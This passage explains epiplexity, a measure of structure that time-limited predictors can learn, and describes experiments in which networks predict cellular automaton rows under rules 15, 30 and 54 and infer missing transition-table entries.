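A secure generator's output has low Kolmogorov complexity because the shortest program that produces it may contain the secret seed. Epiplexity is based on a program that must assign good probabilities without being given the seed. No fast program can predict the output noticeably better than chance, so the best one is the very short program that gives every bit a probability of one half. Finzi and colleagues prove this for polynomial time limits, assuming that secure generators exist. Levin complexity doesn't capture the difficulty of prediction either, because it counts the time needed to run the program but not the time needed to find the seed.

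Researchers estimate epiplexity by training networks, because nobody can search all programs. A simple estimate adds up the excess of the log loss at each point in training over its final value. If a network keeps improving for a long time, it has absorbed a lot of structure. This method is partly heuristic, and a more rigorous one usually gives figures several times smaller, though the two mostly rank data sets in the same order. Both methods also count the computation spent on training, whereas a time limit on an inductor's programs counts only the time needed to run them.

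One experiment used rows of black and white cells that change by fixed rules. Each network was given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The networks quickly learned all there was to learn about rule 15, which produces regular patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from random. On rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so program length alone does not explain the difference.

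In another experiment, the networks learned a form of inference that the source of the data never used. The source produced sequences of eight symbols from a table of the chances that each symbol follows each other one. The networks received the table with some entries missing, and learned to use the entries they had and estimate the rest from the sequence. This slightly supports Christiano's view that prediction can teach a program to infer, but these networks are far from a reasoner that derives approximations from physics, and even further from one with goals.

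The experiment closest to the case of a universe that takes too long to simulate used rule 54 again. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out the intermediate rows, which let them apply the short rule repeatedly. At small compute budgets, the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues interpret this rise as the networks learning more about the moving patterns that the rule produces and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short rule.

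Below that budget, the best predictor was a long collection of shortcuts, even though a very short exact rule existed. The evidence for what the shortcuts were is indirect, because it comes from the networks' losses and not from inspecting the networks themselves. The experiment also measured only how well the networks predicted one kind of row, so it couldn't have shown them using the exact rule to derive shortcuts, as a physicist does. Finzi and colleagues expect such sudden drops to be uncommon in natural data, where a larger budget usually reveals more structure.
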